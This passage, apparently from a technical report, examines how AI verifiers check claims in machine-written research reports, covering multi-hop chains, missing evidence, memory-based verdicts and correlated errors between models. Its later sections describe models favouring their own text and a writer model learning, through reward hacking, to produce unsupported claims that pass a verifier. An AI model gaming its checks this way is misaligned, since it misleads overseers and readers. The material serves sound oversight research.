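A cautious overseer can require a claim to pass checks both as a whole and fact by fact. The system in *Attributable by Construction* (2026) tests a whole sentence against its cited passages, then tests each small fact in it, and accepts the sentence only if every test passes. The first test can catch a wrong connection between facts, and the later ones can catch an unsupported detail in a mostly correct sentence.

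### Following the chain one step at a time

Some claims come without all the sources needed to check them, so the verifier has to search for the rest. A search for "Acme founder born in France" would probably miss source B, which contains neither "Acme" nor "France". The verifier should first search for Acme's founder, then for the birthplace of that founder, the engineer Marie Keller, and finally check whether her birthplace, Strasbourg, is in France.

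Models can lose track of such a search. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search agent asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. Wei and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4o-mini a running list of its unanswered sub-questions. On 1,000 questions, they compared it with an agent that had the same documents and search tool but no list.

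With the list, the agent gave 234 wrong answers without ever retrieving a necessary passage, down from 382. The ordinary agent could therefore have found many of the missing passages if it had searched for them. But the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. The agent with the list more often gave up or marked a sub-question as answered before it had enough evidence. Part of that increase may come from the list itself, which made premature answers easier to see, but better searching still helps little if the model misjudges what it finds.

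Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, address this by checking each step before the model takes the next one. (Their system is unrelated to the claim splitter of the same name.) The model that answers the question must write its reasoning as a series of single links. For Acme, these would be:

1. Acme, founded by, Marie Keller.
2. Marie Keller, born in, Strasbourg.
3. Strasbourg, located in, France.

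A separate verifier reads the question, the passages and the links written so far. It checks first whether the new link connects to the earlier ones, then whether the passages contain the people, places and relation in that link, and finally whether the relation is the right one. If source A called Keller an employee of Acme, the first link would fail. When a link fails, the verifier explains the fault and suggests a correction, and the answering model can try up to three times. When a passage is missing, an extended version of the verifier writes a new search query.

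Kwon and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter verifier for this job on about 11,500 examples, most of them with planted errors. It raised the average accuracy of five small and mid-sized answering models from 76.7% to 85.6% on 3,000 questions, each with ten passages. When the answering models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.2%. The verifier helped stronger models less. On 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, but these gains could partly be due to chance.

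These tests measured correct answers, so they don't give false-pass rates for claims in a report. But the method suits reports if the writer model must state its chain. An overseer can then see which link failed, and a person can check one link without repeating the whole search. The verifier must still confirm that "Marie Keller" refers to the same person in the first two links. Kwon and colleagues had to add training examples because their early verifier confused similar names.

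### Scores on multi-hop claims

HoVer, the best-known test of verifiers on claims of this kind, has claims that need facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) explains that HoVer's creators added steps, or "hops", by replacing names with details from linked articles. For example, one claim calls a racing driver only the rookie of the year in the 1997 CART season, so the verifier must first identify the driver. According to *Trification* (2025), the usual test set has 4,000 claims, of which 1,126 have two hops, 1,835 have three and 1,039 have four.

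Zhao and colleagues, who built ReflectFact, supplied all the necessary evidence and asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each claim in one call. Its macro-F1 was 76.7 on two-hop claims, 73.1 on three-hop claims and 68.9 on four-hop claims. They also tested several methods that divide the work into steps, on HoVer and on a similar dataset called EX-FEVER, with the same underlying model:

| Method | HoVer | EX-FEVER |
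|---|---|---|
| Whole claim in one call | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| HiSS, which splits the claim and judges the parts | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Factcheck-GPT, which also splits the claim | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| ReflectFact | 78.5 | 83.8 |

Splitting claims hurt results on HoVer and helped on EX-FEVER. ReflectFact also splits the claim, but it re-examines each reasoning step in light of the overall task. Without that re-examination, its score on four-hop claims fell from 73.7 to 70.0.

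In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that splitting a claim into parts was less accurate than judging it directly on both datasets. With GPT-3.5, direct judgement was right on 61.7% of three-hop HoVer claims and splitting on 57.3%. They also found that accuracy first rose and then fell as a model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Their own system, a small model trained to keep its chains short, scored 73.4%, 63.2% and 60.9% on claims with two, three and four hops. It is sensible to split a claim into no more steps than it needs and then judge the whole claim again.

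The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than all of these and would probably score higher. But long chains remain difficult for newer models, at least in related tasks. In *VAKRA* (2026), which tests models on questions that require a series of tool calls, every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer. Verifiers can also miss a gap in the chain. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) removed one link from the evidence for HoVer claims, and trained classifiers still called 10% to 43% of the claims supported, depending on the classifiers' training examples.

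### How errors add up along a chain

If a verifier judges each of three steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five steps, this falls to 59%. To get three steps right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 96.5% accurate on each.

Errors in the three steps are rarely fully independent. They tend to coincide when the steps share a cause of difficulty, such as a badly scanned document or a confusing name. All three steps would be right 90% of the time if their errors always occurred together, and 70% of the time if no two ever did. The true value lies between these limits, and the estimate that assumes independence is close to the lower one.

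Errors can also spread from one step to the next. A verifier that picks the wrong founder will look up the wrong birthplace, however well it reads source B. But a wrong step doesn't always change the verdict. If the verifier mistakenly concludes that Keller was born in Lyon, it will still accept the claim that she was born in France.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 967 four-step questions, measuring accuracy on each step and on the full question. GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step, answered the separate steps correctly 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the time when given the correct answers to the earlier ones. Multiplying these rates predicts 66% accuracy on the full questions, but it scored 70.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.1%, compared with a predicted 67%. The questions offered four options, so lucky guesses alone could explain the difference. On questions where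 models had answered every separate step correctly, they got the full question right only about 60% of the time when answering without written reasoning.

Suppose a verifier accepts a claim only if all three links pass, and it has the error rates of GPT-5.4-mini in the test by Leung and colleagues: 18% false rejections and 14% false passes. If its errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%, of claims whose links are all supported. A claim with exactly one unsupported link will pass with probability 0.14 × 0.82², or about 9%. Checking every link therefore reduces false passes from 14% to about 9%, but increases false rejections from 18% to about 45%. If a claim is false because the sources describe two different Marie Kellers, every link is still supported, so the claim passes about 55% of the time, as often as a true one. The real error rates should be lower, because single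 links are simpler than most claims in that test.

### Comparisons, trends, causes and "most studies find"

The important sentences in a research report usually compare figures, describe a trend, explain a cause or sum up a literature. All of these combine several facts, but some don't connect them in a chain of steps that a verifier can follow.

Checking a comparison usually requires several sources, and software can do the final calculation. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a checker that sorts claims in AI-written memos by type and checks claims about growth by comparing or recalculating figures. One memo gives net sales of $102.5 billion, up 7.9% from $94.9 billion a year earlier. The rounded amounts give 8.0%, but the unrounded amounts could give anything from 7.9% to 8.1%, so the checker should accept the claim. It should also confirm that both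 amounts use the same definition of sales and cover periods of the same length, because otherwise the comparison could be false even if the arithmetic is correct.

Checking a claim about a trend may take much more evidence than a report cites. "Acme's sales rose every year from 2015 to 2025" requires eleven annual figures, while the first and last show only that sales were higher at the end. *Evergreen* (2026), which tests claims about large collections of records, makes the same point about "all reviews are positive". One negative review refutes the claim, but confirming it may mean reading over a thousand reviews. Vague words such as "common" can't be checked until someone sets a threshold, and Evergreen's tests do so, for example by requiring that a complaint appear in at least 10% of reviews. "Steadily" and "sharply" need similar definitions.

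Causal sentences can seem to be supported by a chain of sources when they aren't. Suppose a report states that Acme's sales rose because it cut its prices, and cites one source for the price cut and another for the sales. Both facts may be true even if sales rose because a competitor went bankrupt, so the two sources together don't show that the price cut caused the rise. If Acme's managers credited the price cut in their annual report, the verifier can check a sentence that attributes the explanation to them. If the writer model drew the conclusion itself, the verifier can only mark it as an inference. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) makes this easier by requiring AI tools to label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles.

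To check a claim that most of the cited studies find an effect, a checker can list the studies, record what each found, and count them. It must count studies rather than papers. Suppose a report cites seven papers, of which five find an effect, and four of those five analyse the same trial. If the other papers all describe separate studies, only two of four studies found the effect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting papers that share a dataset as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give too much credit to several papers from one trial, and tests a prompt that makes the model group the evidence by trial before judging the claim.

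Unlike "most of the cited studies find", "most studies find" is a claim about the whole literature. To check it, an overseer would need to know how the writer model searched, which studies it found and why it left some out, as in a systematic review. Otherwise the model could cite only studies that found an effect, and each citation would still pass a check against its source.

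## Claims whose evidence is missing

When a verifier returns "not enough information", the overseer learns that the claim is unsettled but not why. Suppose the Lake Orrin report adds that the new sewage works halved its phosphorus discharge in 2010, and cites a county newsletter. Four different situations could produce the same verdict:

| Situation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence exists | Nobody measured the discharge. | Removing or softening the claim |
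| The search missed the evidence | The works' annual report has the figures, but the search didn't find it. | A better search |
| The verifier misread the evidence | The verifier had the annual report, with 8 tonnes for 2009 and 4 for 2010, but didn't compare the two. | A second reading |
| The cited source is silent | The newsletter describes the opening of the works and gives no figures. | A different citation, if one exists |

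These situations can overlap. The newsletter may lack discharge figures because nobody measured the discharge, or because the figures are in the annual report. A check against the newsletter alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

The sewage claim is unsupported because the newsletter contains no evidence for or against it. Calling the claim false would require contrary evidence, such as figures showing the same discharge in both years.

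The share of claims that a source doesn't support can be much larger than the share it contradicts. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. A yes-or-no check would have reported nearly 32% as "not supported", and many readers would have taken that as the error rate.

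Even the 1.2% may be too high. A person reviewed 99 of the verdicts, 33 of each kind, and classed only 24 of the claims as refuted, so at least nine of the model's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong.

A careless prompt can cause this confusion. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, a study of medical questions, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) told a model to mark an answer false if a text contradicted or did not support it, and unknown if the model could not confidently infer the answer. An answer that the text never mentions fits both labels. A better prompt would require the model to quote a passage that contradicts the answer before marking it false.

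Missing evidence counts against a claim when the source should be complete. If a company's complete list of directors omits a name, that is good evidence that the person isn't a director, but the verifier has to know that the list is complete.

### Deciding from memory

A verifier may accept a claim that the passages don't support, because it learned the fact in training. Some models still give definite verdicts after researchers remove the evidence.

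In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a verifier a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and had it return a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. Then they deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. The original sentences supported or refuted every claim, so a verifier that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone.

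Often it didn't. After the researchers deleted the sentence behind "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", a small Llama model could go on accepting the claim, citing an irrelevant sentence or none at all. The table shows how often each verifier gave the correct verdict on FEVER claims, calculated from the published scores:

| Verifier | All sentences present | After one deletion | After four deletions |
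|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Memory doesn't explain every verdict that stayed the same after one deletion. A document may state the same fact twice, or the verifier may have cited the wrong sentence, leaving the real evidence in place. Evidence is less likely to remain after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini and the untrained Llama still gave many of their original verdicts. All of these models are old now, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

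Ordinary fine-tuning raised the verifier's accuracy but made its answers almost independent of the evidence. The training examples always included the evidence, and Deng and colleagues had left out every claim labelled "not enough information", so the model was never trained to abstain. A verifier trained on all three labels would probably do better.

Their remedy, called REAL, uses each training claim twice, once with all the sentences and once without the evidence. Let *c* be the claim, *S* the full set of sentences, *E* the evidence within it and *l* the correct verdict. Training minimises

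−log *P*(*l*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(not enough information, no evidence | *c*, *S* without *E*)

This loss is small only if the model gives the correct verdict and evidence for the full set and abstains when the evidence is removed. Human annotators rarely mark every supporting sentence, so the researchers had three other models look for more and added those that a majority found. Without this step, they would have trained the model to abstain on some claims whose evidence was still there.

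The effect carried over to three datasets on science, climate and COVID-19 without further training. When one sentence was deleted, the model correctly stopped giving 92% to 96% of the verdicts it had got right. But with all the sentences present, it was right on only 75% of the climate claims, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. It may have learned to abstain too readily. The researchers also excluded claims that never had enough evidence, so the tests don't show how well REAL handles them.

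An overseer who can't retrain a verifier can still test it by having software delete the passages it cited and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict stays the same, and no other passage supports it, the verifier was probably relying on memory rather than checking the source.

### Abstaining with the evidence in hand

The opposite error is to leave a claim undecided when the evidence is available. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, by Pavlíček's group, traces the evidence for 293 claims from the collection to the final verdict. The claims come from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, a search selects up to eight passages. A nine-billion-parameter model marks which passages support or refute the claim and gives a verdict. Software then changes any verdict that fails one of several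 rules to "not enough information".

In the main experiment, the researchers used small collections that held only the evidence chosen by the original annotators. A single search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Still, 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted ended up undecided, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of the 33 and reached a verdict on the other 18, but a rule overturned those verdicts.

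One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". Four other claims went wrong in the same way. Software that derived the verdict from the passage marks would have got all five right.

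Eight more of the 18 came from a rule for claims about what someone said. The software applied this rule whenever it found a reporting verb, and it mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for one. The rule withheld ten verdicts in all, seven of them correct. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

Rules like these are meant to make each verdict traceable to a passage, because a reader can do little with one that isn't. The rule for conflicting evidence changed five verdicts, all of them wrong. But the rules also introduce errors, and an overseer can measure those errors only by saving each verdict from before and after the rules run.

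Where the model itself abstained, it mostly seems to have required stronger proof than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the model didn't conclude that it wasn't a horror film, which is reasonable because a film can be both. Four claims came from satirical or fake news sites. The evidence established where they came from, but the reason the model gave for abstaining was that the evidence didn't cover the event itself. In another case, the model abstained because it didn't divide two counts to check a percentage. Claude proposed these explanations and nobody validated them independently, so they are only suggestive.

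Other models abstained too. Ten models given identical passages left between 8% and 38% of the supported or refuted claims undecided, with the nine-billion-parameter model having the lowest rate. The researchers didn't check whether these passages contained the necessary evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

### Searching a full collection

The researchers then repeated the main experiment with all 5.4 million pages of a Wikipedia snapshot and with a large web archive for each AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

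For AVeriTeC, missing pages are a likely cause. Only 39 of 99 archives contained every page the annotators had cited, and the search returned all the cited pages for just six claims.

On Wikipedia, 128 claims had complete evidence, and the search missed it for 19 of them, but the model judged 101 of the 128 correctly in both experiments. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The model was right about 49 of them with the small collections and only 14 with the full one, mostly because it gave definite verdicts instead. Some of these verdicts may have been justified by pages the annotators didn't use, but nobody checked.

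The small collections point to another explanation. For 39 of the 65 claims, the collections contained nothing on the subject, and the model was wrong about only one of these claims. For the other 26, they contained evidence for a related claim, and the model was wrong about 15. A verifier can apparently recognise irrelevant passages quite well, but is less reliable when a passage is on the right subject and lacks the necessary fact. Most bad citations in a research report are to passages of the second kind.

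More searching didn't recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, with no clear gain. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search did, which is within the margin of error. A stronger model might search more effectively.

### Undecided and conflicting claims

*AVeriTeC* (2023) adds a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for true claims that mislead by omitting context. One such claim, from 2020, is that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but an estimate for 2018 showed a sharp rise in carbon dioxide emissions, so a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" would leave out part of the evidence.

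Verifiers rarely recognise such cases. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that seven teams entered. No system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on undecided or conflicting claims. The average score was 0.03 on undecided claims and 0.02 on conflicting ones, compared with 0.28 on refuted claims.

These scores count a verdict only if the system also found enough of the annotators' evidence, which makes all of them low. Undecided and conflicting claims also made up only about 6% of the test, so a team lost little by ignoring them, and some did. But human reviewers found the same weakness when they read the evidence the systems had retrieved. When the reviewers considered that evidence insufficient, the systems had still given a definite verdict about 70% of the time, though this figure seems to rest on only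 37 cases. Pavlíček and colleagues note that AVeriTeC's original baseline almost never identified conflicting evidence even when it had the annotators' own evidence, so poor searching isn't the whole problem.

The competition allowed only open models that fit on one graphics card. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that allowed commercial models and used claims with images. On undecided claims, a system built on GPT-5.1 scored 0.14, one built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.05, and the winning system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. On conflicting claims, the winner scored 0.29 and all the others scored zero. There were only about 21 undecided and seven conflicting claims, so 0.14 means three correct answers and 0.29 means two. These are too few claims to rank the models, but none of the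 models did well on them.

Training can help, at least on familiar material. *OpenFC* (2026) trained a verifier with reinforcement learning, and its F1 improved for all four AVeriTeC verdicts. On another dataset, F1 for conflicting evidence rose from 33 to 76. But the trained verifier became worse at recognising undecided claims about climate, so an overseer should test this ability on the subjects the reports cover.

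### Whether stated confidence reveals missing evidence

By default, a small model used as a verifier is unlikely to report lower confidence when evidence is missing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Stated confidence is a more useful signal in larger models. Ranjan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 use its own knowledge to judge answers to medical questions. When one correct and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The verdicts it marked "unknown" also tended to have low confidence.

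Models' confidence scores need correcting. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found average gaps of 16 to 27 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy in four models. Adjusting the scores using questions with known answers shrank the gaps to about 3 points or less. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), asking a model to assess its own answer reduced the gap only from 36 points to 34, while training the model to state its confidence reduced it to under 4.

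All of these tests measure confidence that an answer is correct, and a verifier can be confident of that without any evidence. A model that remembers that Queen is a British band may rightly be 99% sure of the claim, even if the cited page is about something else. For a source check, the model's confidence has to depend on the passages.

Models need special training for their confidence to reflect the evidence they are given. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models different amounts of evidence for the same question and trained them to predict how often they would answer correctly in each case. The models' confidence then changed with the evidence, and its Brier score, a measure of error, fell by up to 60%. The tests covered clinical diagnosis and questions that combine several facts. The method might also work for citations, but these tests don't show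 that. Low confidence from a verifier without this training is a good reason to recheck a claim, but high confidence doesn't show that the source supports it.

### Claims of absence

Research reports often state that nobody has done something, for example that no study has tested a phosphate ban on an alpine lake. No single source can establish such a claim, though one study can refute it. If a 2022 review found no such study, that supports only the claim that the review found none, because its search may have missed a study or one may have appeared since.

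A claim that something is absent is easier to check when it covers a closed set. Anyone can read all twelve trials in a review to verify that none lasted longer than a year. For an open-ended claim, the best available evidence is a record of a search that found nothing.

How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find the study. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a study exists, and *h* the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that a study exists is

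*p*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *ph*)

Suppose *p* is 50% and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 30% chance of finding the evidence, assuming it exists, *p* falls only to 41%. If that chance was 80%, *p* falls to 17%, and if it was 95%, to about 5%.

Those values of *h* are realistic for web searches. Akhtar and colleagues report how often different queries found complete evidence for 20 AVeriTeC claims. Searching for the claim itself succeeded for 6 of the 20, questions written by a model for 9, and questions written by human annotators for 16. A much larger set of queries succeeded for 19, but a model was given the annotators' answers to write some of them, which isn't possible when nobody knows whether an answer exists. The sample is small, and finding an obscure study may be harder than finding evidence for a public claim. Still, if a search for "no study has tested this" finds nothing, that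 is very weak evidence that no such study exists.

A useful search record lists the databases, the exact queries, the date, the number of results, which results the model read and why it excluded the rest. The search software should save all this itself, because the writer model's description of the search may be wrong. The record should also list pages that failed to load. In Cao and colleagues' collection, software extracted usable text from only about 62% of the web addresses found with text queries. Some of the empty pages were behind logins.

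With such a record, an overseer can confirm that a given search found nothing on a given day, but can't rule out studies that are unpublished, in another language or described in different terms. To estimate *h*, the overseer can list ten known studies on a neighbouring question and see how many a similar search finds. The report should claim only what the record supports, such as "a search of two named databases in November 2026 found no study of a phosphate ban on an alpine lake".

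### What to do with an undecided verdict

Another search makes sense only if it might find something new. In the medical study, Ranjan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reconsider every question on which it had marked at least one answer "unknown". With definitions from a medical dictionary, its accuracy over all answers rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. When it reconsidered the same material without them, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The comparison is rough because that test used only 100 of the 1,000 questions. The published prompt for the second round also revealed that exactly one answer was correct, which could account for some of the gain.

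Together with the tracing study, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Look at the text the verifier received. If a page was empty, cut off or behind a login, fetch it again before doing anything else.
2. Compare the verifier's original verdict with the final one. If a rule overturned it, or the written reasoning contradicts it, another search won't help. Have a second model judge the same passages, and send the claim to a person if the two disagree.
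3. Ask the verifier which fact is missing. If a document probably records that fact, such as the sewage works' discharge in 2009, search for it specifically and judge the claim again with the new passages.
4. Stop if the search finds nothing relevant. Mark the claim "no support found", not "false", and have the writer model cite another source, soften the claim or remove it.
5. If the facts are all there and only a calculation is missing, let software do it. If the verdict depends on how much a reader may infer, as with the satirical news sites, send the claim to a person.
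6. Send conflicting evidence to a person with the passages from both sides. For an important claim of absence, send the search record too, so that the person can judge whether the search was wide enough.

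## When the verifier shares the writer's errors, or the text is made to pass

A false-pass rate measured on ordinary text predicts how a verifier will do on a new report only if the writer model's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. Suppose a source states that algae in Lake Orrin's northern basin fell to 40% of their earlier level, and the writer model reports that they fell by 40%. A verifier that tends to misread that phrase the same way will accept the claim, however many other errors it catches. The measured rate can also be too low if training has taught the writer model what the verifier accepts, if someone has planted pages to deceive the verifier, or if the verifier works less carefully than it could.

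### Models that are wrong in the same way

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

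Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers would tempt people more than others too. It still limits how much voting can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

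Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

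A test with newer models supports the same conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they fell on exactly the same questions.

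The effect on a double check is easy to calculate. If two verifiers each miss a share *m* of unsupported claims, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 10%, this equals 1% plus 9% times the correlation. The table applies this formula to 1,000 unsupported claims, of which the first verifier misses 100. The value 0.39 comes from a panel of nine models described below.

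| Correlation between misses | Claims both verifiers miss | Claims the second verifier catches of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second check lets through six times as many errors as you would expect from multiplying 10% by 10%. The measured correlations cover all kinds of errors, including the equivalent of false rejections, so the correlation for missed claims alone could be higher or lower.

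The same arithmetic applies to the writer model and its verifier. If each misreads 10% of passages and their misreadings have a correlation of 0.56, the verifier repeats about 60 of every 100 of the writer's misreadings, rather than the 10 expected if their errors were independent. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation directly. As Pavlíček and colleagues point out, Kim's and Goel's groups compared models that answered the same question independently, which is not quite what a writer and a verifier do.

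### How far reading the source helps

Access to the source should remove one important kind of shared error. Models trained on much the same web pages learn the same falsehoods, so a verifier that relies on memory will accept a writer model's false claim when both have learned it. A verifier given the textbook can read there that a Taylor series is an infinite sum, whatever it learned in training. This works only if the verifier uses the text, and some verifiers gave the same verdicts after researchers deleted the evidence.

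A verifier that reads the source can still misread it in the same way as the writer. The best evidence for this is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used a task close to checking one claim against one source. Nine models from seven families read a short passage and decided whether it implied a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

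Kohli expressed the overlap in errors as a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *φ*, it is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula gives at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the models to reason in writing before judging raised the correlation to 0.46.

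Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine model judges were worth only 2.7 effective votes. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8, roughly twice as many.

About half of the mistakes that all nine models made were too strict, with the models giving a verdict of "contradiction" that most people rejected. In a source check, such mistakes would mostly mean rejecting supported claims or marking unsettled ones as contradicted, which wastes an editor's time but doesn't let an unsupported claim through. Kohli didn't run the same items without the passages, so the study shows that models still share errors when they have the source, but not how many shared errors the source prevented.

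An earlier trial by Pavlíček and colleagues, in which one small model filled every role, shows the same problem. The multi-role procedure reached 50 verdicts on claims with retrieved web pages, and 22 were wrong. The model had also got all 22 claims wrong in a single reading.

### Models judging their own text

The overlap in errors is greatest when the same model writes and checks a text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that software could check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a test. They counted how often a model wrongly passed its own failing outputs and how often it did the same for those of unrelated models.

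On the programming tests, most models were more lenient with their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 about 20 times as likely. GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, so its large ratio partly reflects how rarely it passed other models' failures. On the simpler writing instructions, the ratios were mostly between 1 and 1.5, and only two of the twelve were clearly above 1.

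A model may favour its own answers for reasons other than their style. If it misunderstood a problem when writing a program, it will probably misunderstand the problem again when judging the program. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often favoured the replacement almost as much, and about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much self-preference was justified because the judge's own answer was better, and that harmful self-preference persisted mainly on tasks the judge did badly.

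These results matter more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the risk, since a false pass does the same damage whatever caused it. Hiding who wrote a text does little when the writer and the verifier share a misunderstanding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

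### When verdicts become a training reward

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts to train the writer model. The writer drafts many answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the verifier misjudges a claim, training rewards an unsupported claim or penalises a supported one.

Suppose a verifier accepts 14 of 100 unsupported claims. Ten of the 100 might be of a kind it always accepts, such as claims where the source supports only the first half. It would then accept four of the other 90. Training the writer to pass the verifier favours the kind that is always accepted. If that kind grows to half of all unsupported claims, the false-pass rate rises from 14% to about 52%, although the verifier hasn't changed.

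False rejections distort the writing differently. If a verifier keeps rejecting sound claims that combine two passages, the writer model will learn to avoid such claims and stay close to the wording of one source. The overseer would see fewer warnings and might not notice that the reports had become less useful.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed the first effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A verifier, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, checked which rubric items each answer satisfied. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers, but its verdicts played no part in the training.

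At regular intervals, the researchers took the checklist items that the verifier had just started to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier and subject | Items wrongly credited before training, as a share of all items | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
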